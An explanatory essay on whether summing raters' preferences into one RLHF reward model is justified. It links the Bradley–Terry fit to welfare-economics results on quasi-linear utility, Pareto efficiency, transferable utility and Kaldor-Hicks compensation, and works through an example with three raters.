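# Summing Raters' Preferences into One Reward: When Is It Justified?

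## What happens to raters' disagreements when one reward model is trained?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it mostly for language models, on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The people who judge are called raters, annotators or labellers. A second model, the reward model, learns from their judgments to give each response a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

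Large projects use many raters, who disagree, but the reward model still gives each response a single number. People may read that number as the sum, or the average, of what the response is worth to each rater. Economists have studied such sums mostly in settings where people can pay one another, and they know fairly exactly when picking the largest sum is a sound way to choose for a group. Whether raters' judgments fit those conditions depends first on what training does to the judgments.

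### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they use the reward model to score many of the language model's responses, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

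The preference data usually come from data vendors, who work from detailed written instructions agreed with the laboratory and deliver labels in weekly batches. A rater sees a prompt and two responses, ideally from a recent version of the model in training, and says which is better. Many interfaces also ask for a grade. A five-point scale might run from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce the grade to a binary label before training the reward model, so a rater who finds B slightly better and one who finds B far better produce the same record, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

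To turn such records into scores, developers assume that raters choose with some randomness and that the odds depend on a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

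Fitting the reward model means finding the function $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. With $n$ records, the estimate is

$$\hat r=\arg\max_r\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{c,i})-r(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

In practice, $r$ is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Gradient descent adjusts the model's weights until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones.

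The last step trains the policy, which is the behaviour of the language model: the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

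The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift into odd responses that score well because of errors in the reward model. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add to one.

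### Where the rater's identity drops out

Suppose three raters, Ana, Ben and Chloe, also use the model they are helping to train. They compare a response typical of a direct policy, D, which answers sensitive questions plainly, with one typical of a cautious policy, C, which hedges and refers the user elsewhere. Ana chooses the direct response, while Ben and Chloe choose the cautious one.

The training data now contain three records without rater IDs. C is the chosen response in two of them and D in the other. If $\Delta$ is the reward of C minus the reward of D, the log-likelihood of the records is $2\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, and its derivative is $2(1-\sigma(\Delta))-\sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative is zero when $\sigma(\Delta)=2/3$, so the fitted gap is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, in favour of C.

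One distracted person who picked C two times out of three would have produced the same fit. The fitted model represents a conflict between people as noise around a single shared ranking. Liu and colleagues write that the formula itself "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", meaning that the same probability law governs every label, whoever gave it.

The policy step can then magnify the result. Suppose the reference policy was equally likely to give either response. With $\tau=1$, the trained policy gives C two thirds of the time, which matches the split among the raters. If the developer loosens the penalty to $\tau=0.1$, the odds for C become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. Ana then sees the behaviour she prefers about once in a thousand prompts.

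Some pipelines discard dissent even before they fit the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that when several raters judge the same pair, developers typically combine the judgments before fitting anything. The combined label may be a majority verdict or the percentage of raters on each side. A majority verdict turns the three judgments into one record, C over D, and Ana's judgment is lost. Taken alone, that record has no finite best fit, because the likelihood keeps rising as $\Delta$ grows. The rest of the data limits the gap, as does passing over the data only once, which Lambert describes as the most common practice. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly from comparisons, uses the same triples and the same formula, so it does not recover the lost dissent.

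Developers don't have to fit the data this way. A dataset can record which rater gave each label, and statisticians have proposed several ways to use that information. One gives rater $j$ a reliability parameter $\beta_j$ and multiplies the reward gap in the formula by it. For any positive $\beta_j$, everyone still has the same ranking, so the model treats Ana as an unreliable judge of what Ben and Chloe like. Richer versions let the reward depend on information about the rater, which allows for real differences in taste. They also require developers to choose explicitly what to estimate, a choice the pooled fit makes implicitly. Liu and colleagues see the central difficulty as deciding whether to estimate an average utility, a utility for each subgroup, one for each person, or some robust compromise.

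### How much human preference data remains

Laboratories now use language models as well as people to choose between two responses. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. AI labels have not entirely replaced human ones, however, so how to add up raters' preferences is still a practical question.

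The laboratories' own documents indicate otherwise, though they give little detail about amounts. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (December 2025) lists human annotation among the ways Anthropic acquires data. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, which says that Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning in the training corpus, but that wording could cover preferences supplied by people or by models. Nvidia discloses more. According to Lambert, several of its Nemotron models used a mix of human preference data from the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models.

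The exact balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models is unknown outside the companies. Lambert thinks AI feedback will never fully replace human data, and he reports that frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He describes human labels as noisy but low in bias and AI labels as the reverse. If a single AI judge labels every pair in much the same way, a dispute like Ana's might never appear in the dataset.

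Recent published figures on how often raters agree are hard to find. Coyne says agreement between annotators is frequently low but gives no number. The firmest figure he reports is from 2022 and concerns raters' agreement with OpenAI's researchers, not with each other. OpenAI used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off when hiring raters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Such a cut-off removes some disagreement before labeling begins, so high agreement in the resulting data would be weak evidence of how much people in general agree.

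### What it would mean to add up the raters' preferences

The word "utility" has two meanings, and whether a sum makes sense depends on which one is meant. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If the numbers represent only this order, the utility is ordinal. Scores of 1 and 2 then carry the same information as scores of 1 and 500, and any transformation that keeps the order represents the person's preferences equally well.

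With cardinal utility, the differences between numbers also have meaning, so Ben's step from his worst outcome to his middle one can be as large as his step from the middle one to the best. The classic way to define this equality is through gambles: Ben is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking an even chance of the best and the worst. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey a few axioms behaves as though maximising the expected value of such a function. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says the method relies on this result to justify a scalar reward, but that essentially none of its conditions hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling and shift with the framing of the question.

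Even if we grant the axioms, a cardinal utility function leaves two constants free. If $u$ represents Ben's preferences, so does $a\,u+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The constant $b$ moves the zero point, and $a$ changes the unit. No choice Ben could make, even among gambles, would show that one value of $a$ is the right one.

Two standards for a good collective choice treat this freedom very differently. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The utilitarian sum of an outcome $y$ is the total of everyone's utility with equal weights,

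$$W(y)=\sum_i u_i(y)$$

and for a fixed group of people the outcome with the largest sum also has the largest average.

We can assign numbers to the strength of the three raters' preferences. Ana values the direct policy D 10 points more than the cautious policy C. Ben values C 6 points more than D, and Chloe values C 3 points more than D.

| | D minus C | D minus C, with Ben's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
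| Ana | +10 | +10 |
| Ben | −6 | −12 |
| Chloe | −3 | −3 |
| Total | +1 | −5 |

On the first set of numbers, the sum favours D by 10 to 9. Doubling Ben's scale changes none of his preferences, including those over gambles, but the sum then favours C by 15 to 10. Both policies are Pareto efficient before and after the change, because switching in either direction makes somebody worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore does not depend on the choice of units, and for the same reason it cannot help a developer choose between the two policies.

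Summing also requires a reason to treat one unit on Ben's scale as equal to one unit on Ana's. Economists call this unit comparability. It requires less than a full comparison of how well off people are, because adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities raises the totals for D and C by 100 each and leaves the gap between them unchanged. In this example, the training records cannot establish the common unit. Ben picks C in both columns of the table, so the three records are the same in both cases. The reward model fitted to them puts C ahead by 0.69, even though the utilities in the first column put D ahead.

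### What a label is supposed to express

Even when raters' utilities share a common unit, adding them assumes that each label reflects what the rater wants for their own sake. Coyne distinguishes three roles that labels can play in RLHF, and none of them is to express the rater's self-interest.

He calls the first role extension. Raters stand in for the developers and make the judgments the developers would have made, given time. InstructGPT is his clearest case, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the second role, a label is evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a stated dosage is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether most people would find a reply offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant here, because the company mostly let its raters interpret those two words as they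 saw fit and did not filter the raters by agreement. In the third role, raters have authority. They act like a small legislature for the wider public, and their decision gives developers a reason to comply even if the developers think it mistaken. Coyne holds that a lone rater lacks this authority. The raters must be a random or representative group, and the developer must have consented to be bound by their decision.

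Ana's 10 means something different in each role. If the three raters are checking a dosage, it measures how much she minds, which has no bearing on whether she is right. A developer should then weight the raters' judgments by reliability, or follow the majority if the raters judge independently and are each equally likely to be right and better than chance. If the raters are standing in for researchers at OpenAI, the 10 carries no weight, because the researchers may overrule all three. The case for counting it is stronger if the raters have authority, because their own views then matter in themselves. But legislatures count votes rather than how strongly each member feels. Coyne starts from majority rule, while leaving room for further moral argument about the rule, and a majority here picks C.

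Summing utilities answers the question only if each label expresses the rater's own interest in how the model behaves and the developer aims to serve those interests. This reading of the labels is not one of Coyne's three. Reading them as evidence about a community's preferences can overlap with it, if the raters are a fair sample and each reports a personal preference. The total should then include the whole community's utilities, of which the raters' are a sample.

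Probably little real preference data fits this description. Professional workforces label the data for the most popular models, and Lambert lists as open questions whether these workers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences recorded at work carry over to the people who later use the model. The instructions themselves are often ambiguous. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or the rater's own sense of those words. He suspects that such confusion explains part of the low agreement between raters. If he is right, summing over a pooled dataset would add one person's stake in the outcome to another's guess about what the company wants.

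## When does maximising the sum of utilities coincide with Pareto efficiency?

Even if the labels express what Ana, Ben and Chloe each want for themselves, a developer who adds up their utilities still has to justify the common unit. Economists have studied a setting where this justification is unnecessary because people care about money as well as the decision, and can pay one another. Under a few further conditions, an outcome in this setting is Pareto efficient exactly when the decision has the largest total value, measured in money, and no money is wasted.

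### Measuring each rater's stake in dollars

Write $x$ for the decision, which here is the choice between the direct policy D and the cautious policy C. Write $t_i$ for the transfer to person $i$: the money that person receives from the others, or a negative number if the person pays. Person $i$ has quasi-linear utility if

$$u_i(x,t_i)=v_i(x)+t_i$$

The value $v_i(x)$ depends on the decision but not on how much money the person has. *The Quasilinear Environment* (Narahari, 2012), a set of lecture notes on designing rules for collective decisions, adds a term for the money each person starts with. We can leave out that term because it is the same under every decision.

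Ben's preferences take this form if he prefers more money to less, if some amount of money would make up for the difference between any two policies, and if that amount is the same whether he is rich or poor. We can then set $v_i(C)=0$ for everyone. For someone who prefers D, $v_i(D)$ is their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to get D instead of C. For someone who prefers C, $v_i(D)$ is negative, and its size is the least compensation they would accept for D.

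If we read the raters' points as dollars, Ana would pay up to \$10 to have D. Ben would accept D only if he received at least \$6, and Chloe only if she received at least \$3.

When preferences include money, doubling Ben's scale no longer changes the sum. Twice $v_i(x)+t_i$ represents the same preferences, but it also counts each dollar twice. Dividing by two restores the quasi-linear form, and Ben's stake is \$6 again. A stake of \$12 would describe someone with different preferences, who would refuse \$7 to accept the direct policy.

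### A deal that all three prefer

The developer starts with the cautious policy and no payments, then proposes switching to the direct policy on condition that Ana pays Ben \$6⅓ and Chloe \$3⅓.

| | Value of D over C | Transfer | Net gain over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −9⅔ | +⅓ |
| Ben | −6 | +6⅓ | +⅓ |
| Chloe | −3 | +3⅓ | +⅓ |
| Total | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Ana pays \$9⅔ for something worth \$10 to her, and Ben and Chloe each receive a third of a dollar more than the least they would accept, so all three prefer the deal to C without payments. C without payments was Pareto efficient when nobody could pay anybody. It no longer is, even though the raters' preferences are the same, because allowing payments has made this deal available.

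No deal works in the opposite direction. Starting from D without payments, Ben and Chloe would together pay up to \$9 to switch to C, but Ana would want at least \$10. Payments only move money between the three, so they cannot make up for the \$1 of total value lost in the switch.

### The theorem and its proof

In general there are $n$ people and a set of possible decisions, one of which has the largest total value. (If the set is finite, there is always at least one.) The people can make payments of any size, but no money comes in from outside, so $\sum_i t_i\le 0$. The theorem is that a decision $x^*$ with transfers $t^*$ is Pareto efficient if and only if

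$$x^*\ \text{maximises}\ \sum_i v_i(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i t_i^*=0$$

The second requirement is budget balance. Narahari proves the theorem as a lemma and calls a decision "allocatively efficient" if it maximises the total value.

For the first direction, suppose $x^*$ maximises the total value and the transfers sum to zero. The utilities then add up to $\sum_i v_i(x^*)$. Any other possible outcome $(x,t)$ has total utility

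$$\sum_i v_i(x)+\sum_i t_i\ \le\ \sum_i v_i(x)\ \le\ \sum_i v_i(x^*)$$

If $(x,t)$ made someone better off and nobody worse off, its total would exceed $\sum_i v_i(x^*)$, which is impossible. So $(x^*,t^*)$ is Pareto efficient.

For the other direction, we take an outcome that fails one of the requirements and build a better one. Suppose first that the transfers sum to less than zero. Then an amount $S=-\sum_i t_i^*$ of money has left the group. If we keep the decision the same and give each person $S/n$, the transfers sum to zero and everyone is better off.

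Now suppose that $x^*$ does not maximise the total value. Some decision $y$ has a larger total, by an amount $G=\sum_i v_i(y)-\sum_i v_i(x^*)>0$. Switch to $y$ and set the new transfers to

$$t_i=t_i^*+\big[v_i(x^*)-v_i(y)\big]+\frac{G}{n}$$

The term in square brackets cancels what the switch does to person $i$. It pays people who lose by the switch exactly their loss, and charges people who gain exactly their gain. Over the whole group these terms add up to $-G$, so they leave $G$ dollars over, and the last term shares those dollars equally. The new transfers therefore have the same sum as the old ones, and no outside money is necessary. Each person's new utility is

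$$v_i(y)+t_i=v_i(x^*)+t_i^*+\frac{G}{n}$$

which is $G/n$ more than before. Everyone is better off, so the original outcome was not Pareto efficient, and the proof is complete. With C as $x^*$, D as $y$ and no payments at the start, $G$ is \$1 and the formula gives the transfers in the table.

Narahari's draft notes contain a slip at this step. He compensates the people who lose by the switch but leaves the main gainer's transfer unchanged. Ben would receive \$6 and Chloe \$3 while Ana paid nothing, so the \$9 would have to come from outside the group, which the set-up rules out. He makes a similar slip with wasted money by cancelling one person's whole payment, which may be more than the amount wasted. Charging the gainers and returning only the amount wasted fixes both steps without changing the result.

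### What the assumptions do in the proof

If an outcome maximises the sum of utilities, it is Pareto efficient. Proving this uses the rule against outside money, and the result would hold even if people could not pay each other. The converse, that every efficient outcome maximises the sum, requires more. Its proof has to construct payments, which is where each assumption about money is needed.

Everyone has to value money, and every dollar Ana gives Ben has to reach him in full. If Chloe had no use for money, no payment could compensate her for losing the cautious policy, so C would stay efficient however much Ana offered. Hours of computing time could also serve as the shared good, if all three valued them and each person's utility increased linearly with the hours they held.

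Without wealth effects, the amounts don't depend on how much money each person has. Under the formula, Ben receives \$6. This assumes that \$6 is still the right compensation after he has received it, and would have been right if he had started out richer. If his stake varied with his bank balance, the total could be higher for D under one distribution of money and higher for C under another. In *Allocation and Distribution*, a lecture on public finance, Bergstrom (2002) calls the assumption of no wealth effects "not very realistic" for public goods such as street lighting, which everyone in a community shares. If it held, rich communities would choose the same public goods as poor ones, and he reports that the evidence strongly refutes this. A single policy that serves all users is also a public good in this sense.

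People also need enough money to make the payments. Bergstrom gives an example of what can happen otherwise. Two people start with 3 units of a private good between them, which they can consume or turn, one for one, into a public good. Each person's utility is $X_i+\sqrt{Y}$, where $X_i$ is their private consumption and $Y$ is the amount of the public good. Total utility is highest, at 4, when they make one unit of the public good and consume the other 2 units of the private good.

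Now suppose the first person controls everything. She produces only ¼ of a unit of the public good and consumes the other 2¾ herself. Her utility is 3¼ and the second person's is ½, for a total of 3¾. The outcome is Pareto efficient even though the total is below 4. Raising the public good to one unit at the first person's expense would lower her utility by ¼ and raise the second person's by ½. He would still gain if he compensated her for the ¼, but he has nothing to give her.

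Bergstrom shows that if the amount of the public good can vary smoothly and preferences meet some conditions on their shape, such exceptions arise only where someone has no private good. If only a few separate levels are available, as in the choice between D and C, exceptions can arise even when everyone has some private good. If Ana has only \$5, for example, she can't cover the \$9 that Ben and Chloe need, so C without payments is efficient, although D has the larger total value. For the theorem to select D, Ana needs at least \$9 to spend as well as her \$10 stake.

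*Quasilinear, Overlapping-Generations Economies*, a paper on investments that outlast the people who make them, points to another limit on payments. It calls the match between efficiency and the largest surplus the "global equivalence principle", and states it for economies in which everyone is alive at the same time. With several generations, the simple surplus calculation must be extended.

Budget balance forbids both outside money and waste. If a sponsor would always add another dollar, every outcome could be improved and none would be efficient. The rule against waste excludes outcomes such as one where the developer adopts D, Ana pays \$10, Ben receives \$6, Chloe receives \$3, and the last dollar disappears. D is the right decision, but all three are only as well off as under C, and returning the dollar to any of them would be an improvement. If the dollar went to a payment company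 instead, its owners would gain it, and the outcome's efficiency would depend on whether they count as part of the group.

If fees took a tenth of every payment, C without payments would be efficient again, because Ana would have to pay her full \$10 to deliver \$9 and nobody would gain. D's total is higher by only a tenth of Ana's stake, so the case for D depends on low transfer fees.

The rule against outside money also means that the values must include the cost of the decision. Narahari gives the example of a project that costs 50, which two people would share equally. If each is willing to pay 20, the project is worth −5 to each after the cost, and they should not build it. If they ignored the cost, they would see a total value of 40 and go ahead, even though they would be 10 short. If one is willing to pay 20 and the other 60, the net values are −5 and 35, so the second can compensate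 the first. In the rater example, if the direct policy cost the developer \$2 more to run than the cautious one, and the developer's money counted, the total for D would fall from +1 to −1.

### Why no ethical comparison is necessary

The \$10 measures what Ana would give up and the \$9 measures what Ben and Chloe would accept, not how happy any of them would be. The textbook chapter *Aggregation*, on learning from human preferences, calls such valuations utility "in money terms". It introduces raters' disagreements through voting rules, and adds up valuations only when it discusses auctions and similar schemes, where people make payments.

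Suppose a dollar makes 100 times as much difference to Ana's happiness as to Ben's. We could record this by multiplying her utility by 100, which gives $100\,v_{\text{Ana}}(x)+100\,t_{\text{Ana}}$. As with Ben's doubled scale, nobody's preferences change, so the same outcomes are efficient and D still has the largest total in dollars. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on how much each person's happiness counts, or even on whether happiness can be compared between people.

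For the same reason, the theorem doesn't support the claim that D does more good than C. Inferring that from D's larger dollar total requires assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and the theorem does not rely on comparisons of that kind.

It also doesn't determine who should receive the surplus, the \$1 by which D beats C. The table splits it equally, but Ana could pay Ben \$6 and Chloe \$3 and keep the whole dollar, or pay Ben \$7 instead so that he gets the dollar. D without any payments is also efficient, and so is D with a payment of \$1,000 from Chloe to Ana. Total utility is the same in each case, and the theorem does not rank one above another. Some of these outcomes leave Ben and Chloe much worse off than C did, so efficiency doesn't guarantee any particular person a gain over the starting point.

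Who pays depends largely on who has a right to what. If users are entitled to the cautious policy, C, unless they agree to give it up, Ana has to pay at least \$9. If the developer may adopt the direct policy, D, without asking anyone, she pays nothing, because Ben and Chloe can't offer her enough to change it. Bargaining leads to D in both cases. Economists call this result the Coase theorem. *Transferable utility and demand functions* (Chiappori and Gugl, 2020) describes in general terms the property it relies on. If we plot the combinations of utility that payments can reach under each policy, the utilities in each combination add up to 0 under C and 1 under D. The two sets are parallel, so no distribution of money can make C the better choice.

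Bergstrom connects this separation to Richard Musgrave's proposal for a government with an Allocation Branch, which decides, for example, how much of a public good to provide, and a Distribution Branch, which decides how income and wealth are divided. With quasi-linear utility, the Allocation Branch can almost ignore the Distribution Branch, as long as everyone is left with some private goods. It would still have to learn how much people value the options, and people may have reasons to misstate this. A developer who maximises the raters' total in dollars is acting as an Allocation Branch. Unless someone also decides how income and wealth should be divided, the total can't show whether the result is fair.

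### How far the result extends beyond quasi-linear utility

Quasi-linear utility is the simplest case of a broader condition, transferable utility. Utility is transferable if people can pass it between them one for one, so that only the total limits what each can have. Under Chiappori and Gugl's definition, we must be able to choose a utility scale for each person so that the utilities add up to the same total at every efficient outcome, and the same scales must work at all prices and incomes. This is a condition on preferences alone, so the scales need not measure anyone's welfare.

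A wider family of utility functions meets the condition. Let $m_i$ be the money person $i$ holds after all transfers, and let $M$ be the total held by the group. The family is

$$u_i(x,m_i)=A(x)\,m_i+B_i(x),\qquad A(x)>0$$

The function $B_i$ can differ from person to person, but everyone has the same $A$. Quasi-linear utility is the case in which $A(x)=1$ for every decision. Adding up the utilities gives

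$$\sum_i u_i=A(x)\,M+\sum_i B_i(x)$$

The total depends on the decision and on how much money the group has, but not on who holds it. The compensation argument therefore still works. If $y$ has a larger total than $x^*$, by $G$, switch to $y$ and give person $i$ the holding

$$m_i'=\frac{A(x^*)\,m_i+B_i(x^*)-B_i(y)+G/n}{A(y)}$$

These holdings add up to $M$, and each person's utility rises by $G/n$. As before, the payments must be possible and nothing may go to waste.

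The wider family allows some wealth effects. For a switch from C to D, person $i$'s willingness to pay is

$$p_i=\frac{\big[A(D)-A(C)\big]m_i+B_i(D)-B_i(C)}{A(D)}$$

where $m_i$ is now the person's money before the switch. Wealth can raise or lower this amount, but an extra dollar must change it equally for everyone. Suppose $A(C)=1$ and $A(D)=1.1$. Moving \$11 from Ana to Ben then lowers her willingness to pay for D by \$1 and raises his by \$1. The total stays the same, and so does the efficient policy. A richer group may choose differently from a poorer one, but dividing the same wealth differently doesn't change the decision.

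Cornes and Bergstrom (1983), in *Independence of Allocative Efficiency from Distribution in the Theory of Public Goods*, study an economy with one private good and any number of public goods. They show that, under some regularity conditions, the efficient amount of public goods is independent of the distribution of income if and only if preferences belong to this family.

The common $A$ is essential. In his lecture, Bergstrom gives Claude the utility $X_C Y^2$ and Dorothy the utility $X_D Y$. Both are linear in private consumption, but $A$ is $Y^2$ for Claude and $Y$ for Dorothy. If each unit of the public good takes one unit of the private good to produce, and they start with $W$ units of the private good, the efficient amount of the public good is $(W+X_C)/2$. This amount rises with Claude's private consumption, so an Allocation Branch could not choose it without knowing how much of the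 private good Claude will get. If Claude and Dorothy both had the utility $XY^2$, the efficient amount would be the same however they divided the rest.

Other economists have found the corresponding conditions for other kinds of economy. Bergstrom and Varian (1985), in *When Do Market Games Have Transferable Utility?*, show that in markets for private goods, again under regularity conditions, utility is transferable if and only if preferences have the Gorman polar form. This means that, on a suitable scale, the most utility a person can get at given prices rises in a straight line with income, with the same slope for everyone. Chiappori and Gugl cover economies with any number of private and public goods. They prove that utility is transferable in these economies if and only if, with the public goods held fixed, each person's highest attainable utility is linear in private spending, again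 with a common slope.

They also show that when there are several private goods, transferable utility requires more than agreement on the decision. In one of their examples, a husband and wife have different tastes, but every efficient outcome at given prices and income includes the same amount of the public good. On suitable utility scales, either spouse can give up utility to the other at a constant rate, but that rate changes with the price of one of the private goods. A sum with fixed weights would therefore match the trade-off at one price but misstate it at another.

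Transferable utility also limits how people's preferences may differ, which Chiappori and Gugl see as probably its main drawback. Ana, Ben and Chloe can disagree as much as they like about the policies themselves, because $B_i$ can be different for each person, but the choice of policy must change the value of an extra dollar in the same way for all of them. If the direct policy made money more useful to Ana but not to Ben, for instance because she could use its plain answers to invest, no single $A$ would fit them both.

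A stronger condition is that an efficient outcome must stay efficient under any redistribution of private goods. *On strong independence of allocative efficiency from distribution* (Kleinberg, Ma and Weiss, 2012) shows that this requires everyone to have the same utility function, $A(Y)X_i$, with no personal term $B_i$. It therefore cannot be guaranteed for people who disagree about the public good, as the three raters disagree about the policy.

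## What does the sum justify when the losers are not compensated?

Ana paid Ben and Chloe in the deal that made all three raters better off. No one makes such payments when a developer trains a language model. Raters earn money for labelling, but their pay doesn't depend on which policy the training produces. If Ben earns \$1 for his label, he has that dollar under both the cautious policy, C, and the direct policy, D, so he is still \$6 worse off under D than under C.

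Most of the people whom a policy affects are users who never label anything, and their total gain or loss can have the opposite sign from the raters'. Suppose that, of a thousand users, 250 have Ana's preferences, 375 have Ben's and 375 have Chloe's. The raters' total is \$1 in favour of D, but the users' total is \$875 in favour of C.

### What survives without transfers

Without transfers, a policy with the largest total utility is still Pareto efficient, but an efficient policy need not have the largest total. For example, a developer can have the model behave like D with probability $p$ and like C the rest of the time, since a policy already assigns probabilities to responses. If the raters care about the average result, then relative to C, Ana gets $10p$, Ben gets $-6p$ and Chloe gets $-3p$. Raising $p$ helps Ana and hurts the other two, and lowering it does the reverse, so every mixture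 from $p=0$ to $p=1$ is efficient. The total gain is $p$, so a developer who maximises the total chooses $p=1$, where Ben and Chloe lose the most.

Efficiency does rule out some policies. If the model added a page of boilerplate that all three raters disliked, removing it would be better for everyone. But this follows from the raters' agreement, without adding up their utilities.

### Every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum

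When developers can mix policies, each efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, $\sum_i w_i u_i$, for some choice of weights. To prove this, represent each policy by a point whose coordinates are the three raters' utilities, and let $U$ be the set of points that the available policies can reach. $U$ is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points, because the developer can mix the two corresponding policies.

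Take an efficient policy with utilities $u^*$, and let $H$ be the set of points where every rater has more than at $u^*$. $H$ is also convex. It doesn't overlap with $U$, because a shared point would be an available policy that everyone preferred. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat surface fits between any two convex sets that don't overlap. This means that there are weights $w_i$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

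$$\sum_i w_i u_i\ \le\ c\ \le\ \sum_i w_i h_i\qquad\text{for every } u \text{ in } U \text{ and every } h \text{ in } H$$

No weight can be negative. If Ben's weight were negative, the right-hand sum would fall below $c$ as his utility in $H$ grew without limit. Points in $H$ come as close as we like to $u^*$, so $\sum_i w_i u_i^*$ is at least $c$. Since $u^*$ is in $U$, the sum is also at most $c$. It therefore equals $c$, and no available policy has a larger weighted sum. The surface is called a supporting hyperplane because it touches $U$ at $u^*$.

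The argument allows some weights to be zero. If every policy is a mixture of policies from a finite list, we can always find weights that are positive for everyone. Conversely, any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is efficient.

If Ana has a weight of 0.9 in the example and Ben and Chloe each have a weight of 1, switching from C to D changes the weighted sum by $0.9\times10-6-3=0$, so C, D and every mixture of the two tie. If Ana's weight is slightly above 0.9, D has the largest weighted sum, and if it is slightly below, C does.

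The result depends on the developer being able to mix policies. Suppose a third policy, M, gives Ana 4, Ben −3 and Chloe −1.5, again relative to C. If the developer can only choose C, D or M outright, M is efficient, since neither C nor D is better for all three, but no weights make it the best choice. A mixture of C and D with $p=0.45$ would give 4.5, −2.7 and −1.35, which is better for everyone, so its weighted sum is higher than M's. That sum can't exceed the larger of the sums for C and D, so at least one of them also has a higher sum than M. If the developer can mix policies, M is no longer efficient and so is no longer an exception to the result.

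When the raters could pay one another, their weights had to be equal, because only equal weights gave all the efficient outcomes the same total. With weights of 0.9 for Ana and 1 for Ben, each dollar she paid him would raise the weighted sum by ten cents, so the sum would keep rising until she ran out of money. Without payments, efficiency is compatible with a weight of either 0.8 or 1 for Ana, and the two lead to opposite policies. Choosing equal weights is therefore a decision about who should gain and who should lose. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem supports weighted sums on other grounds, but it does not determine the weights either.

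### Compensation that nobody pays

In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for reforms that help some people and hurt others. A reform passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and harmed landowners. He called compensating the landowners "a political question on which the economist, qua economist, could hardly pronounce an opinion". Hicks didn't recommend compensation in every case either, but he urged reformers to be more explicit about what kind would be appropriate, such as a change in taxes.

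With quasi-linear utility, one policy passes the test against another exactly when its total value is larger. D passes against C because Ana's \$10 would cover the \$9 that Ben and Chloe need. This seems to give the developer a reason to maximise the sum without arranging any payments.

The usual reply is that compensation Ben could have received does him no good. We can see what the test leaves out if we split the switch from C to D into two steps. In the first, the developer adopts D, Ana makes the payments in the earlier deal, and everyone gains a third of a dollar. In the second, the developer cancels the payments, so Ana gets back \$9⅔, Ben loses \$6⅓ and Chloe loses \$3⅓. Efficiency supports the first step but not the second, which only moves money from Ben and Chloe to Ana and leaves the total unchanged. Anyone who defends the whole switch has to defend that redistribution too.

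Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* describes a dam that provides hydroelectric power for a region's towns but floods the fields in a river valley, leaving the farmers with only hillside grazing for their sheep. The dam passes the test if the townspeople could more than cover the farmers' losses and the cost of the dam. One objection is that the dam may make rich people richer and leave poor people about as poor as before, which could be true even if the townspeople compensated the farmers.

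Kaldor's division of labour is easier to accept where a government can use taxes to correct the distribution afterwards. A developer who trains one model for everyone normally has no comparable way to correct it.

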